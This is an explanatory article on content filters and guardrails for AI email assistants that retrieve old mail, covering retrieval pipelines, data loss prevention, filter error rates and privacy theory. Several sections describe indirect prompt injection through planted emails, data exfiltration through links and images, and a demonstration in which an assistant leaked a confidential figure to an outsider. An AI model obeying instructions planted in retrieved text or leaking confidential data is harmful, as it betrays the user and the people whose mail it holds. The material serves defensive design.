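# Content filters and guardrails for AI assistants that draw on a user's email archive

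## How an email assistant uses old messages

An AI email assistant answers questions about a person's mail and drafts messages in that person's name. It uses a large language model, a program trained on very large quantities of text to produce new text in response to a prompt. The training data ordinarily excludes the user's own mailbox, so the model alone cannot supply details such as the price a supplier quoted in March. Other software searches the mailbox and adds the best matches to the prompt, along with the user's request. An assistant that retrieves documents for the model in this way is called a retrieval-augmented assistant, and the retrieved messages and files on which the model bases its answer are called grounding data.

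An email assistant with access to a user's archive can draw on years of old messages. Some contain information that nobody meant to be reused, such as salary figures and withdrawn offers, and others were sent by strangers to steer the assistant. Companies therefore add guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that can block, alter or flag its inputs and outputs. A check strict enough to hold back every risky message will also hold back some that the user needs.

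### From the mailbox to the draft

The email company Shortwave published an unusually detailed early account of such a system in *A deep dive into the world's smartest email AI* (Jayathilaka, 2023). It follows a question through every stage, from the search index to the finished answer. Suppose a Shortwave user asks what her firm agreed with a caterer last spring.

Shortwave starts processing messages before the user asks a question. When it takes in a message, an embedding model converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Shortwave stores these lists in a database with a separate partition for each user.

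GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, first selects the kinds of data needed to answer the user's question. A request to reply "like I've done in the past" needs the open thread, the email history and a drafting tool, while a question about the world's longest river needs none of these. If the mailbox is relevant, a model rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own. In Jayathilaka's example, a user who has just asked about a flight to Phoenix adds "What about Jonny?", and the system rewrites this to ask when Jonny lands there. Further model calls, running in parallel, identify names, keywords, labels and date ranges and give each a confidence score.

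The assistant then runs two searches. A conventional search matches words, dates and addresses. The other compares the embedding of the question, *q*, with the embedding of each message, *m*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them: *q·m* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖). The value approaches 1 as the directions of the two embeddings get closer. A message about "the menu for the April dinner" can therefore score well for a question about the caterer, even if it doesn't contain the word "caterer".

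Together the searches often return a thousand messages or more, and the prompt has room for a few dozen. Shortwave cuts the list down in two passes. The first takes the similarity scores and adjusts them by rule: messages from the right period or mentioning the right people move up, and promotions move down. The software then loads the full text of the leading messages, cuts it into fragments of limited length, and hands the fragments to a cross-encoder, a slower model that takes the question and one fragment together and scores how relevant the fragment is. (Many other systems cut messages up before indexing them. Either way, the model that writes the answer may receive a passage without the rest of its message.)

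Shortwave's assistant puts the best fragments into one large prompt, along with the question and instructions on format and citation. GPT-4 then writes the answer in a single call. Shortwave chose this design because long chains of calls had lost data and added errors at each stage. A last step adds source citations and, where appropriate, a button that inserts the draft. Answering nearly every question took three to five seconds. The user then reads the text and decides whether to edit, send or discard it.

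An email assistant can still retrieve old messages. Shortwave's rules favour recent mail only when the question seems to call for it, and the date adjustment lowers the scores of messages from outside the relevant period without excluding them. None of the ranking signals that Jayathilaka lists measures whether a message is true, confidential or fit to repeat to someone else. To write in the user's voice, the system also loads a description of her style and some relevant sample emails, so the prompt may include an email to one client while the model writes to another.

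### Which old mail current products reach

Shortwave presented this as its first version, and models have improved a great deal since, but the order of the steps has stayed the same. Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* describes the same two steps, a search for the most relevant emails and then an answer generated from them. Microsoft describes a similar sequence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Copilot takes the user's prompt and consults Microsoft Graph, the service that connects an organisation's mail, files and calendars, and a "semantic index" of embeddings. It then sends an enlarged prompt to the language model and processes the response before returning it to Outlook or another application.

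How far back such a search can go depends on where the mail is stored. Copilot can use the emails, calendar events and metadata in a user's main mailbox only if that mailbox is in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Access widened in early 2026, when Microsoft (2026) scheduled a version of Copilot Chat in Outlook that covers the entire inbox for eligible subscribers without a paid Copilot licence. Microsoft's *MC1246031* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced support for shared and delegated mailboxes from April. Microsoft now describes that support as available, subject to each user's existing folder permissions, although its *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* (2026), last updated in February, still lists both types of mailbox as unsupported. Copilot Chat can summarise and draft in these mailboxes but cannot yet send from them. Copilot in Outlook still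 cannot access messages encrypted with S/MIME or Double Key Encryption.

Sources conflict on whether Copilot can use mail in an Exchange Online archive mailbox, a second store attached to a user's account for older items. The February FAQ excludes archive mailboxes from Copilot's functions in Outlook, and Microsoft lists archived mailbox data as unsupported in the semantic index. But Office 365 for IT Pros, a publication for administrators of Microsoft's software, reported later in 2026 that Copilot does find and use archived items because Microsoft Search indexes them. The report is compatible with the limits of the semantic index, since Copilot also uses keyword search, which could find an archived message that has no embedding. It is harder to reconcile with the FAQ, unless the FAQ covers only the functions inside Outlook and not Copilot's general chat. If the report is correct, an organisation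 can't rely on the archive to keep old mail away from Copilot.

A lot of old mail ends up in the archive. Some organisations set rules that move messages there at a fixed age, such as two years in Microsoft's example. Microsoft's *MC1191923* (2025) announced a second mechanism, rolling out from January 2026. Once a mailbox passes 96% of its quota, Exchange Online moves the oldest items to the archive, by default for any user who has one. Copilot can therefore reach the oldest mail of people with nearly full mailboxes only if it can reach the archive.

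Google has published less about the limits for Gmail. Its assistant, Gemini, can find information in previous emails and Drive files, answer questions about the user's primary calendar, and suggest replies to a thread, according to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*. Users can choose which sources Gemini may search. Availability varies by plan and country. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, AI Overviews in search work only in English and only in the United States, while the side panel works worldwide in more than two dozen languages for eligible business plans. None of the three help pages gives an age limit for messages or states whether archived, spam or deleted mail counts. Archiving also means something different in Gmail, where it removes a message from the inbox view but leaves it in the same mailbox.

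### How a mailbox differs from a document library

Many retrieval-augmented assistants search a collection that somebody has prepared, such as a set of manuals or approved policies. Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing system, now lets an organisation mark certain sites as authoritative, which means someone has taken responsibility for their pages. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, Copilot gives priority to material from those sites.

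Jayathilaka's inventory of a typical inbox includes personal correspondence, calendar invitations, receipts, automatic notifications and newsletters, and they all go into the same index. Documents in a library have current versions. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers when a user points it to an earlier version of a file, and recommends linking to the latest one. But the terms of a negotiation that ran through forty emails may have no latest version to link to, only the last message someone sent.

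Much of the text in an email archive also comes from other people. For example, a colleague may have told only the user about an illness, to explain a missed deadline. The user can reread that message, but if the assistant mentions the illness in a draft to someone else, the colleague has no say in it.

Anyone who has a user's email address can add messages to the archive that the assistant searches. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) warns that mail from outside may be misleading or wrong. It also describes a more serious risk, indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a retrieved message as an instruction, although the user never gave it. This works because the model receives the request and the retrieved mail in one prompt, with no firm barrier between what the user wants and what a correspondent wrote.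 Attackers have a strong reason to try this on Copilot because it can access everything the signed-in user can open. The article cites EchoLeak, a case in which a single incoming email carried the instructions.

For nearly every item, a mailbox supplies provenance, the record of where text came from, such as its sender and domain. Several controls that companies now sell depend on provenance.

### Where the filters sit

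A guardrail can act at three points along the path that the caterer question took. An input filter checks the user's request before the search begins. A retrieval filter controls which stored messages may reach the model. An output filter checks the answer or draft before anyone sees or sends it. According to Microsoft, Copilot runs "responsible AI checks" and security, compliance and privacy reviews after the model responds. Even before any of these filters act, Microsoft's mail-security product, Defender for Office 365, can quarantine an email that contains a prompt injection.

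Access permissions serve a different purpose, which is to control who can open a message. Copilot retrieves only what the user could already open. This is a substantial protection in a shared document system, but it excludes almost nothing in someone's own mailbox, because the owner can open all of it. The difficulty there is what happens to a message after it is retrieved. The model's safety training is also separate. Developers train models to decline certain requests and resist certain manipulations, but the organisation using the assistant cannot inspect or adjust this behaviour as it could a rule, because it is part of the model.

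Most of the rules available to organisations rely on sensitivity labels or data loss prevention. A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", attached to a message or file, which other software can read and enforce. A person or an automated tool can apply it. It protects only the items that carry it, and much old mail predates any labelling scheme.

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive material by label, pattern or origin and restrict its use. In Microsoft's version, an administrator can stop Copilot from answering prompts that contain specified kinds of sensitive information (an input filter) or keep labelled emails out of the grounding data (a retrieval filter). When Microsoft announced the rule for labelled emails in 2025, it covered only those sent on or after 1 January of that year.

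A newer DLP rule, in public preview since the summer of 2026, compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own and withholds outside mail from Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros found that the rule also applies to messages already in the mailbox, so Copilot can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. However, the rule did not work on the archived items that Copilot could find.

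### Counting a filter's mistakes

Two numbers measure how well a filter performs. Recall is the share of items it should flag that it does flag. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags. The counts below are made up and assume a mailbox of 1,000 messages.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 49 | 931 | 980 |
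| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even so, 49 of the 65 flagged messages, about three in four, are harmless. Harmless messages outnumber the others in the mailbox by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one.

Retrieval multiplies the effect of filter errors because each request draws on many messages. If a filter with a 5% false positive rate checks 30 acceptable messages for one answer, it will remove 1.5 of them on average. If its errors are independent, the chance that it removes at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Often the loss will not matter, because another message in the thread contains the same fact. But if the filter removes the only message in which a caterer confirmed a price, this is over-blocking, the refusal or removal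 of material that the user legitimately needs. The user may never find out, because an answer written from the remaining messages can look complete.

If a filter has 80% recall and its errors are independent, a sender who tries five different hostile messages has a 67% chance of getting at least one past it. But real errors tend to cluster, so a filter that misses one message will probably miss close copies of it too.

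## What the filters have to catch at each step

The closest thing to an agreed list of the risks is the Top 10 for applications built on language models from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks security problems in software. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August and mapped it to other bodies' frameworks, including those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Prompt injection ranks first for the third edition running, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and then "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires.

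The ranking reflects practitioners' worries more than recorded incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to check, since the count would also be low if attacks were rare. Practitioners' level of worry about sensitive information closely matches the number of recorded incidents. Misinformation ranks only seventh, although it is among the most common risks by incident count.

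The table below organizes the risks by the steps in handling an email. It is a synthesis, not an official standard. Some of the risks come from OWASP's list, which covers every kind of language-model application and isn't organized by these steps. The others come from research on email assistants and from filters that companies already sell. A dash means the step offers little chance to act on that risk.

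| Risk | Indexing | Request | Retrieval | Draft | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive or harmful text | – | Refuse requests to write abuse | Keep abuse that the user needs to find | Remove abuse in the user's name | – |
| Confidential material | Store labels and access rights with each fragment | – | Withhold what recipients may not read | Look for restricted details | Recheck if recipients change |
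| Other people's personal data | Tag health, pay and disciplinary matters | – | Withhold what the task does not need | Remove needless details | Recheck if recipients change |
| Passwords and codes | Mask or leave out | Warn if the user pastes one | Mask any that remain | Block | Block |
| Instructions planted by outsiders | Detect hidden text, record the sender | – | Withhold, or mark as data | Look for departures from the request | Require approval |
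| Outdated facts | Store dates and thread order | Ask about the period if unclear | Find the latest confirmed version | Check figures against dated sources | Show the user the source and date |
| Links or images that carry data out | – | – | – | Remove unapproved addresses before display | Recheck the outgoing message |

### The seven risks

Abusive text is a standard target for general-purpose guardrails, though it has no separate entry in OWASP's ten. An email assistant's filter has to be strict with drafts and lenient with retrieved mail. The assistant should not write insults in the user's name, but the user may need to find insults that someone sent her, for instance to report them. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a simpler arrangement, in which the software checks all the text going into the model and rejects input that it flags. If an email assistant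 put its whole prompt through such a filter, one old message quoting an insult could block the entire answer.

Confidential material can leak when the index doesn't preserve or enforce limits on who may read it. *Data Leakage*, an article from the security company CrowdStrike, explains that the list of people with access to a document is often lost when software splits and indexes it, and that the search may ignore the list even if it is kept. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends an index that enforces permissions, with tags on the stored material to control access. That advice comes from the 2025 edition, but Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories and mostly changed their order. These permissions only determine whether the user may read a fragment, so before the model writes to someone else, the assistant also has to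 check whether that person may read it.

Filters also have to check whether a reply needs the personal data it includes about other people. A reply that introduces a colleague to a client can include her phone number, but a reply about an invoice should not mention her illness. Most business signatures contain phone numbers and email addresses, so a filter that withheld every message containing one would leave little to search. The facts people most want to keep private often have no fixed form. For example, "She'll be out until the treatment finishes" contains no name, number or medical term.

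Passwords and login codes should stay out of the prompt. OWASP's 2026 list includes "hidden context exposure", the risk that an attacker extracts text that the application gives to the model without showing it to the user. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* summarises the advice, which is to assume that others could discover this text and to keep credentials out of it. SecureFlag, a security-training company, counts retrieved text as hidden context, so the same advice covers an old email with a password in it. A user loses nothing when the filter removes an expired login code, but she may be searching for the door code of a rented flat. In that case, the assistant could link to the original message so that the code never passes through the model.

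*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists what an outsider might try to do by planting instructions in a message read by an email and calendar assistant: extract private information, send or alter mail in the user's name, or delete or hide messages the user needs. A filter on outgoing text cannot stop the assistant from deleting a message. At the indexing step, OWASP recommends text extraction that ignores formatting and detects hidden content. It also recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, which suits a company handbook better than an inbox open to anyone.

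Outdated facts fall under what OWASP calls misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine summarises OWASP's advice as basing outputs on authoritative, current sources and having the model verify claims before it acts. The authoritative message in a mailbox is often unclear, but the index can at least preserve dates and the order of each thread. When two messages conflict and neither clearly replaces the other, the assistant should show the user both.

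Links and images can carry data out before anyone sends a message. A program loads a web image by requesting it from an address, which can contain private text. A link's address can also contain private text, which is sent when someone clicks on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe both routes in their discussion of a customer-service chatbot. WithSecure's *LLM application security canvas v2.3*, a checklist from a security consultancy, recommends blocking web addresses and images in a model's output unless they are on an approved list. For images, this check has to run before the draft appears on screen, because the program may load the image before the user reads the draft.

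What the filters must catch at the sending step depends on whether anyone reviews the draft. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish assistants that show the user a draft from "fully agentic" ones that write and send the message themselves. OWASP recommends explicit confirmation before anything irreversible, and SC Media gives writing emails as an example of work that needs human review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think review is a small burden on a desktop, where users expect to check what they asked for, but a considerably larger one through a voice interface. They reject an exemption for mail to colleagues because, although the information would stay inside the organisation, a planted instruction could still produce a message asking a colleague to approve something dangerous. Review can also fail, since tired people approve unsafe actions and even an attentive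 reader can miss information concealed in an ordinary-looking draft.

### Patterns, labels and senders

Pattern matching compares text with a fixed description, such as "sixteen digits, with or without spaces" for a payment card number. This description also fits many order numbers and tracking codes. The software can rule out many of these because the last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others with a rule called the Luhn formula. To test a number, the software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

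For example, developers use the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. Its eight undoubled digits add up to 8. Among the doubled digits, the seven 1s contribute 14 and the 4 contributes 8. The total is 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. About one in ten random numbers passes, so the checksum removes around 90% of the false alarms that unrelated sixteen-digit numbers would cause.

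Some online services issue access keys with a standard prefix, which a pattern can match. Passwords have no check digit, and one that a person made up can be almost any string, so often the best clue is a nearby word such as "login". Patterns also can't detect a confidential plan in ordinary prose, or distinguish this year's price from last year's. They are a poor defence against planted instructions too. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, warns developers about lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

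A label check reads the tag on a message and applies a rule, for example that nothing tagged "Confidential" may enter a prompt for an outside recipient. The same tag always produces the same result, and the check takes almost no computing. It misses mail that nobody labelled and paragraphs copied from a labelled file into a plain email. A tag may also give too little information about who is entitled to see the contents. For example, the client may have signed a contract marked "Confidential" and kept a copy. Abuse, planted instructions and outdated prices pass a label check unless someone has tagged them.

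A sender check first has to establish that a message came from the domain in its "From" line. Mail servers use three standards for this. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server verifies with a key the domain's owner has published. DMARC requires at least one of these two tests to succeed for the domain the reader sees in the "From" line. The filter can then compare that domain with the organisation's own or with a list of known clients.

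A sender check does not show whether an email's content is safe. A message from a hijacked account will pass, as will one from a newly registered domain with valid authentication records. If a colleague forwards an outsider's email, the outsider's words arrive under an internal address. A sender check also cannot distinguish an old price from a new one, or a confidential message from a routine one. Most outside mail is legitimate, so a filter that withholds all of it will also withhold the question the user wants to answer.

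The sender's identity may be more useful for limiting what the assistant can do. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to the level of any party whose text it processes, a principle from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant with a stranger's email in its prompt would then lose access to any tool the stranger could not use. This limits the damage from planted instructions even if no filter recognises them.

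### Classifiers, judges and marked text

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples to score how likely a text is to belong to a category. IBM's filter for hate, abuse and profanity splits text into sentences and gives each a score between 0 and 1. An administrator sets a threshold, and the filter flags every sentence whose score reaches it. A threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 catches more harmful sentences but also flags more safe ones, while 0.8 or 0.9 has the opposite effect. IBM fixes the threshold for its separate personal-data filter at 0.8, and customers cannot change it.

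The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that a score *p* is an accurate probability that a sentence is harmful. Letting a harmful sentence through costs *M*, and blocking a harmless one costs *B*. Blocking is then the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a wrongful block, the threshold should be 0.1, and if the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should be 0.5. The harm from each mistake differs from step to step. An insult in a draft to a client could do serious damage, while the same insult in a search result does little harm to the person who first received it and may be what she was looking for. A single threshold for retrieved mail and drafts will therefore be wrong for at least one of them. The filter's scores may also not be accurate probabilities, so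 an organisation would have to test its settings on its own mail.

A classifier detects only what it was trained to detect. An abuse classifier, for example, will correctly give a confidential price a low score. Scoring each sentence separately also ignores the rest of the message, so the classifier may not distinguish a quoted insult from a new one. IBM's guardrails detect harmful content only in English, which would leave much of a multilingual mailbox unchecked.

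Other classifiers look for planted instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that these classifiers make attacks harder, since the attacker has to deceive both the detector and the main model. But they point out that making a detector more robust against attackers tends to increase its false positives, and that no setting guarantees it will catch every attack.

A general language model can also act as a judge. The developer writes a policy in plain language, adds the text to be checked, and asks for a verdict in a fixed form such as "allow" or "withhold". The developer can change the policy by editing it, without retraining the model. The prompt can also include facts about the situation, so the judge can apply a rule such as "leave out medical details unless the recipient already has them", which would be very difficult to express as a pattern.

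The judge has only the information in its prompt. It can't identify a price as outdated unless the newer price, or at least a clue that one exists, is there too. IBM's Granite Guardian, a model specialised for such judgements, illustrates the problem. One of its categories is groundedness, meaning whether the supplied context supports the claims in an answer. A groundedness check can catch an invented price, but it will pass an old price that the model copied accurately from an old email. (IBM's page also says that the model can filter only user input, which is hard to reconcile with a category that concerns answers.)

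A judge model must also read the suspicious text, so instructions that could mislead the main model could mislead the judge too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise this problem about a classifier that uses a language model to keep a chatbot on topic. The language model makes the classifier more flexible but also exposes it to prompt injection. Restricting the judge to a one-word verdict limits the harm, though the verdict can still be wrong.

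Marking retrieved text as data offers protection without removing anything from the prompt. The software puts each retrieved email between tags, or alters it in some other consistent way, to show where it came from. The prompt also instructs the model to treat the marked text as material to read and never as orders. Red Hat's guidance, *AI security defending against prompt injection and unsafe actions*, recommends strict templates for this. David C cites Microsoft research that found marking makes injection harder, and adds that even simple tags can help.

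David C also explains why marking can't solve prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection, in which text that an attacker typed into a web form could reach a database as a command. Developers fixed this by passing the command and the text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the whole prompt, including the tags. He therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. Marking doesn't address the other risks, since the model can still use a confidential figure that appears between tags.

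### Checking against the recipients

The filters so far examine a message's content, tag or origin. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue that an assistant writing to other people must first consider who will receive the result. Let *A*(*m*) be the set of people who may read message *m*, and let *P* be the user and all recipients. Under their rule, the model may use *m* only if everyone in *P* is also in *A*(*m*) (*P* ⊆ *A*(*m*)). If a message fails this test, an assistant that shows drafts to its user must ask for her explicit consent to include it, and an assistant that sends mail by itself must leave it out.

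Their main argument is that the wording of a request is not enough to determine whether to answer it. A manager and a hostile client might ask for a project's revenue in the same words, but only the manager is entitled to it. In their demonstration, the assistant disclosed a confidential revenue figure to an outsider in a reply that looked innocuous to the user. Output filters have difficulty catching this because the draft looks normal and they have no information about what each recipient may read. The recipient rule would have kept the figure out of the prompt even if no one had recognised the attack.

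The rule is easier to apply to shared documents, which have access lists, than to email. For an ordinary message, the software would probably have to treat the sender and the original recipients as *A*(*m*), which would exclude people who properly learned the same facts elsewhere. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can also be wrong. They have put a related rule into a Microsoft product for training models on company data, but have only proposed the version for email replies.

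A weaker form of the check runs after the model writes the draft. The software compares names, figures and attachments in the draft with restricted messages and the recipient list. It can catch a copied figure but may miss a paraphrase that no longer resembles its source. Neither form of the check tests whether a statement is true, current or polite, and neither stops a planted instruction that makes the assistant hide a message or misquote a price.

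### A reply to Bob

The details of this example are invented, but the names come from Bhatt and colleagues, who call their user Alice and her correspondent Bob. Alice manages accounts at a software company. Bob, a client at another firm, has asked the price of renewing his contract, and Alice tells her assistant to draft a reply. The search returns ten messages. Five are harmless: Bob's question, the current contract, two notes about meeting dates, and an internal email from last week in which Alice's manager approves a renewal price of €19,500. The assistant has to handle each of the other five differently.

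The first is an email from last year in which Alice quoted Bob €18,000. The assistant may use that figure as history, for instance to state the size of the increase, but must not offer it as the new price. Removing it would be a mistake, because Bob will compare the two prices himself and Alice may want to explain the difference.

A draft offer labelled "Confidential" gives the lowest price that Alice's company would accept. The retrieval filter should withhold the draft from the model, though Alice can still open it herself. Instructing the model to keep the figure secret would protect it less, because the figure could still appear in the model's output or influence its wording.

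The search also found a colleague's harassment complaint to Alice, because it mentions a renewal meeting. The complaint describes remarks that a member of Bob's team made to the colleague. The assistant should leave it out of this reply but still find it when Alice prepares a statement for her personnel department. Deleting it from the index would protect the colleague's privacy now, but could harm her if Alice can't find it for the statement.

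In another message, a colleague sent Alice and Bob the password to a shared billing site, along with the date of the next invoice. The software should mask the password and keep the date. Bob already has the password, but he may forward Alice's reply to people who don't.

The last of the five messages came from a stranger. Its subject is contract renewals, and it contains instructions addressed to an AI assistant. The right decision is to withhold it, follow none of its instructions, and tell Alice that it exists. If the same instructions had been in Bob's email, withholding it would also have removed his question, so the assistant would have to rely on marking the text and on limits to what any instruction could achieve.

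The next table shows which filters would pick out each message. It assumes that only the draft offer has a label, that the sender filter withholds all outside mail, and that the recipient filter releases only what Bob sent or received. It omits marking, which withholds nothing.

| Message | Patterns | Labels | Sender | Classifiers | Judge with a policy | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
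| Old price | No | No | No | No | Only with the new price in its prompt | No |
| Draft labelled "Confidential" | No | Yes | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Harassment complaint | No | No | No | Perhaps, if it quotes abuse | Probably | Yes |
| Password | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps | Probably | No |
| Stranger's instructions | Only familiar wording | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |

No filter reliably handles all five cases. The sender filter stops the stranger's message, but it also withholds Bob's question. The recipient filter stops three of the five, but it also withholds the manager's email because Bob never received it. If Alice is reviewing the draft, the assistant can ask her whether to release the approved price, and she can agree with one click. An assistant that sends mail on its own would have to leave out the price, which is the only fact Bob asked for.

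The judge comes closest to covering all five, but if it checks the messages one at a time, it can't detect that the €18,000 price has been replaced. Giving it all ten messages together lets it compare the two prices, but also puts the stranger's instructions in the same prompt, where they could affect its verdict on the other messages.

A combination of filters can do better. The label and recipient checks run first and keep the draft offer, the complaint and the stranger's message away from the model. Alice releases the €19,500 price. If the words around the password are clear enough, a pattern or a classifier finds it and the software masks it. The judge then has to deal only with the two prices, and the dates on the messages show which is newer. Before the draft appears on screen, an output filter removes any link or image that points to an unapproved address.

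Alice reads the draft, finds it correct, and adds Charlie, a consultant who advises Bob's firm, to the recipients. The recipient check has to run again, because Charlie may not be entitled to know what Bob paid last year.

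## Why old messages are hard to judge

Adding Charlie to the reply did not change the text of last year's price email, but it may have changed whether the assistant could use it. Old mail often poses this problem because a filter works on the words of a message, while the right decision can depend on who wrote them, for whom, and what has happened since. Privacy theory explains why those facts matter. A short proof shows what a filter loses without them, and elementary probability shows how quickly small error rates add up in a large mailbox.

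### The terms on which people share information

Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech introduced contextual integrity, now perhaps the dominant academic theory of privacy, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The paper ties the protection of privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. Nissenbaum's later restatement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), describes each movement of personal information as a "flow" with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the terms on which the information moves).

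Those terms can include consent, notice, reciprocity or confidence. Most emails state none of them, and readers infer them from the situation. In two of Nissenbaum's examples, people are angry when a good friend reveals details of their troubled marriage, while tenants readily give a building owner details of their finances. Both kinds of information are sensitive, but only the first disclosure breaks a norm. The theory has no general presumption against sharing, unlike accounts that equate privacy with secrecy.

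An invented case shows how the parameters apply to old mail. In 2022 Priya, an engineer, emailed Alice, her team lead at the time, to explain that medical treatment would make her miss a deadline. Four years later, Bob asks Alice why the 2022 release was late. Alice's assistant searches her email, finds Priya's message, and drafts an answer from it.

| Parameter | Priya's email, 2022 | The draft, 2026 |
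|---|---|---|
| Sender | Priya | Alice, through her assistant |
| Recipient | Alice, as team leader | Bob, a client |
| Subject | Priya | Priya |
| Type of information | Medical reason for an absence | The same |
| Terms | In confidence, to arrange cover | None that Priya agreed to |

Even if the sentence about the treatment is copied word for word from the email into the draft, the sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed. According to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which applies the theory to AI companies that refer users' conversations to the authorities, a change in even one element creates a different flow that needs its own justification. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI system remembers medical details that a user gave while seeking health advice and later uses them to draft an email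 to a colleague. The system held the details legitimately, and the harm comes from moving them to a setting with different norms.

As with the harassment complaint in the reply to Bob, the same sentence may be appropriate to share in another context, for instance if the personnel department needs it to correct Priya's sick pay.

Breaking a norm does not by itself make a disclosure wrong. Nissenbaum next weighs people's interests, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers others as well as themselves. Workplaces also depend on candour. If staff learn that an assistant may repeat their explanations to clients, they will probably give vaguer ones.

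### What changes as a message ages

Labels can record some of these terms, but much old mail has none. A missing label on a new message may mean that someone considered the contents and found them harmless, but messages from before the labelling policy are unlabelled only because nobody had a label to apply. Software will release some confidential messages if it treats unlabelled mail as harmless, and will withhold most of the archive if it treats that mail as confidential. An organisation can use a classifier to label the old messages, but the classifier has little to go on beyond the text, and labels exist to record what the text doesn't show.

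The norms may have changed too. A firm that once told everyone its salary bands may now keep them private. A merger plan stops being secret on the day of the announcement, even if its "Confidential" tag remains for years. It isn't obvious which date's norms should apply, because the sender relied on the norms at the time she wrote, but the new recipient will judge the assistant's draft by today's.

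Contextual integrity describes people by the capacity in which they act, such as physician or customer. A person's capacity can change while their email address stays the same. Alice received Priya's note as Priya's team leader. Alice now manages accounts, and would have no claim to that information if the same thing happened today. Group addresses complicate the recipient rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed, under which everyone who receives a draft must have had access to its sources. If the original went to a project team's shared address, the software needs a way to determine whether to apply the rule using the team's membership on the day of the message or its current membership.

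Quoting a message in a reply separates its text from the record of where it came from. A reply usually includes earlier messages, but its header names only the latest sender, date and recipients. If Priya's note sits at the bottom of a thread that a colleague forwarded in May, the index may record the colleague as the sender and May as the date. A DKIM signature doesn't help, because it applies to the forwarded email as a whole and doesn't verify who wrote the quoted text. Withholding Priya's original also leaves the copies in later replies. And if the colleague sent the thread to Bob by accident, an access check will list Bob as a permitted reader, even though the accident didn't make it proper for Alice to repeat the note.

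Few of these correspondents agreed to the reuse, and many wrote before such assistants existed. That alone does not make the reuse wrong, since consent is only one possible term for sharing information and people have always drawn on old letters without asking. A similar question arose over court records, when defenders of putting them online argued that they had always been public. Nissenbaum responds by comparing all five parameters for paper files in a courthouse and digital records online, which can reveal changes that the word "public" hides. Email reuse has changed too. Alice once had to remember a message, find it, and decide to repeat it, but the assistant now remembers and finds the message, then proposes repeating it.

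Information can also serve a new purpose without reaching anyone new. Suppose Alice asks for a list of Priya's past absences to use in a performance review. Priya is still the sender and the subject, and Alice is still the recipient, so a recipient check would allow the request. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add "use" as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

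### Disagreement about the norms

Critics doubt that the theory of contextual integrity gives definite answers. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) cites several, including James Rule, who thinks conscientious analysts could reach different conclusions from the same facts. Diamantis himself predicts that courts applying the theory would tend to favour corporations over individuals, because its complexity helps the side with more money and experience. An employer that sets the policy for its own filter has a comparable advantage. It benefits from a more useful assistant, and the people its staff correspond with have no say in the policy.

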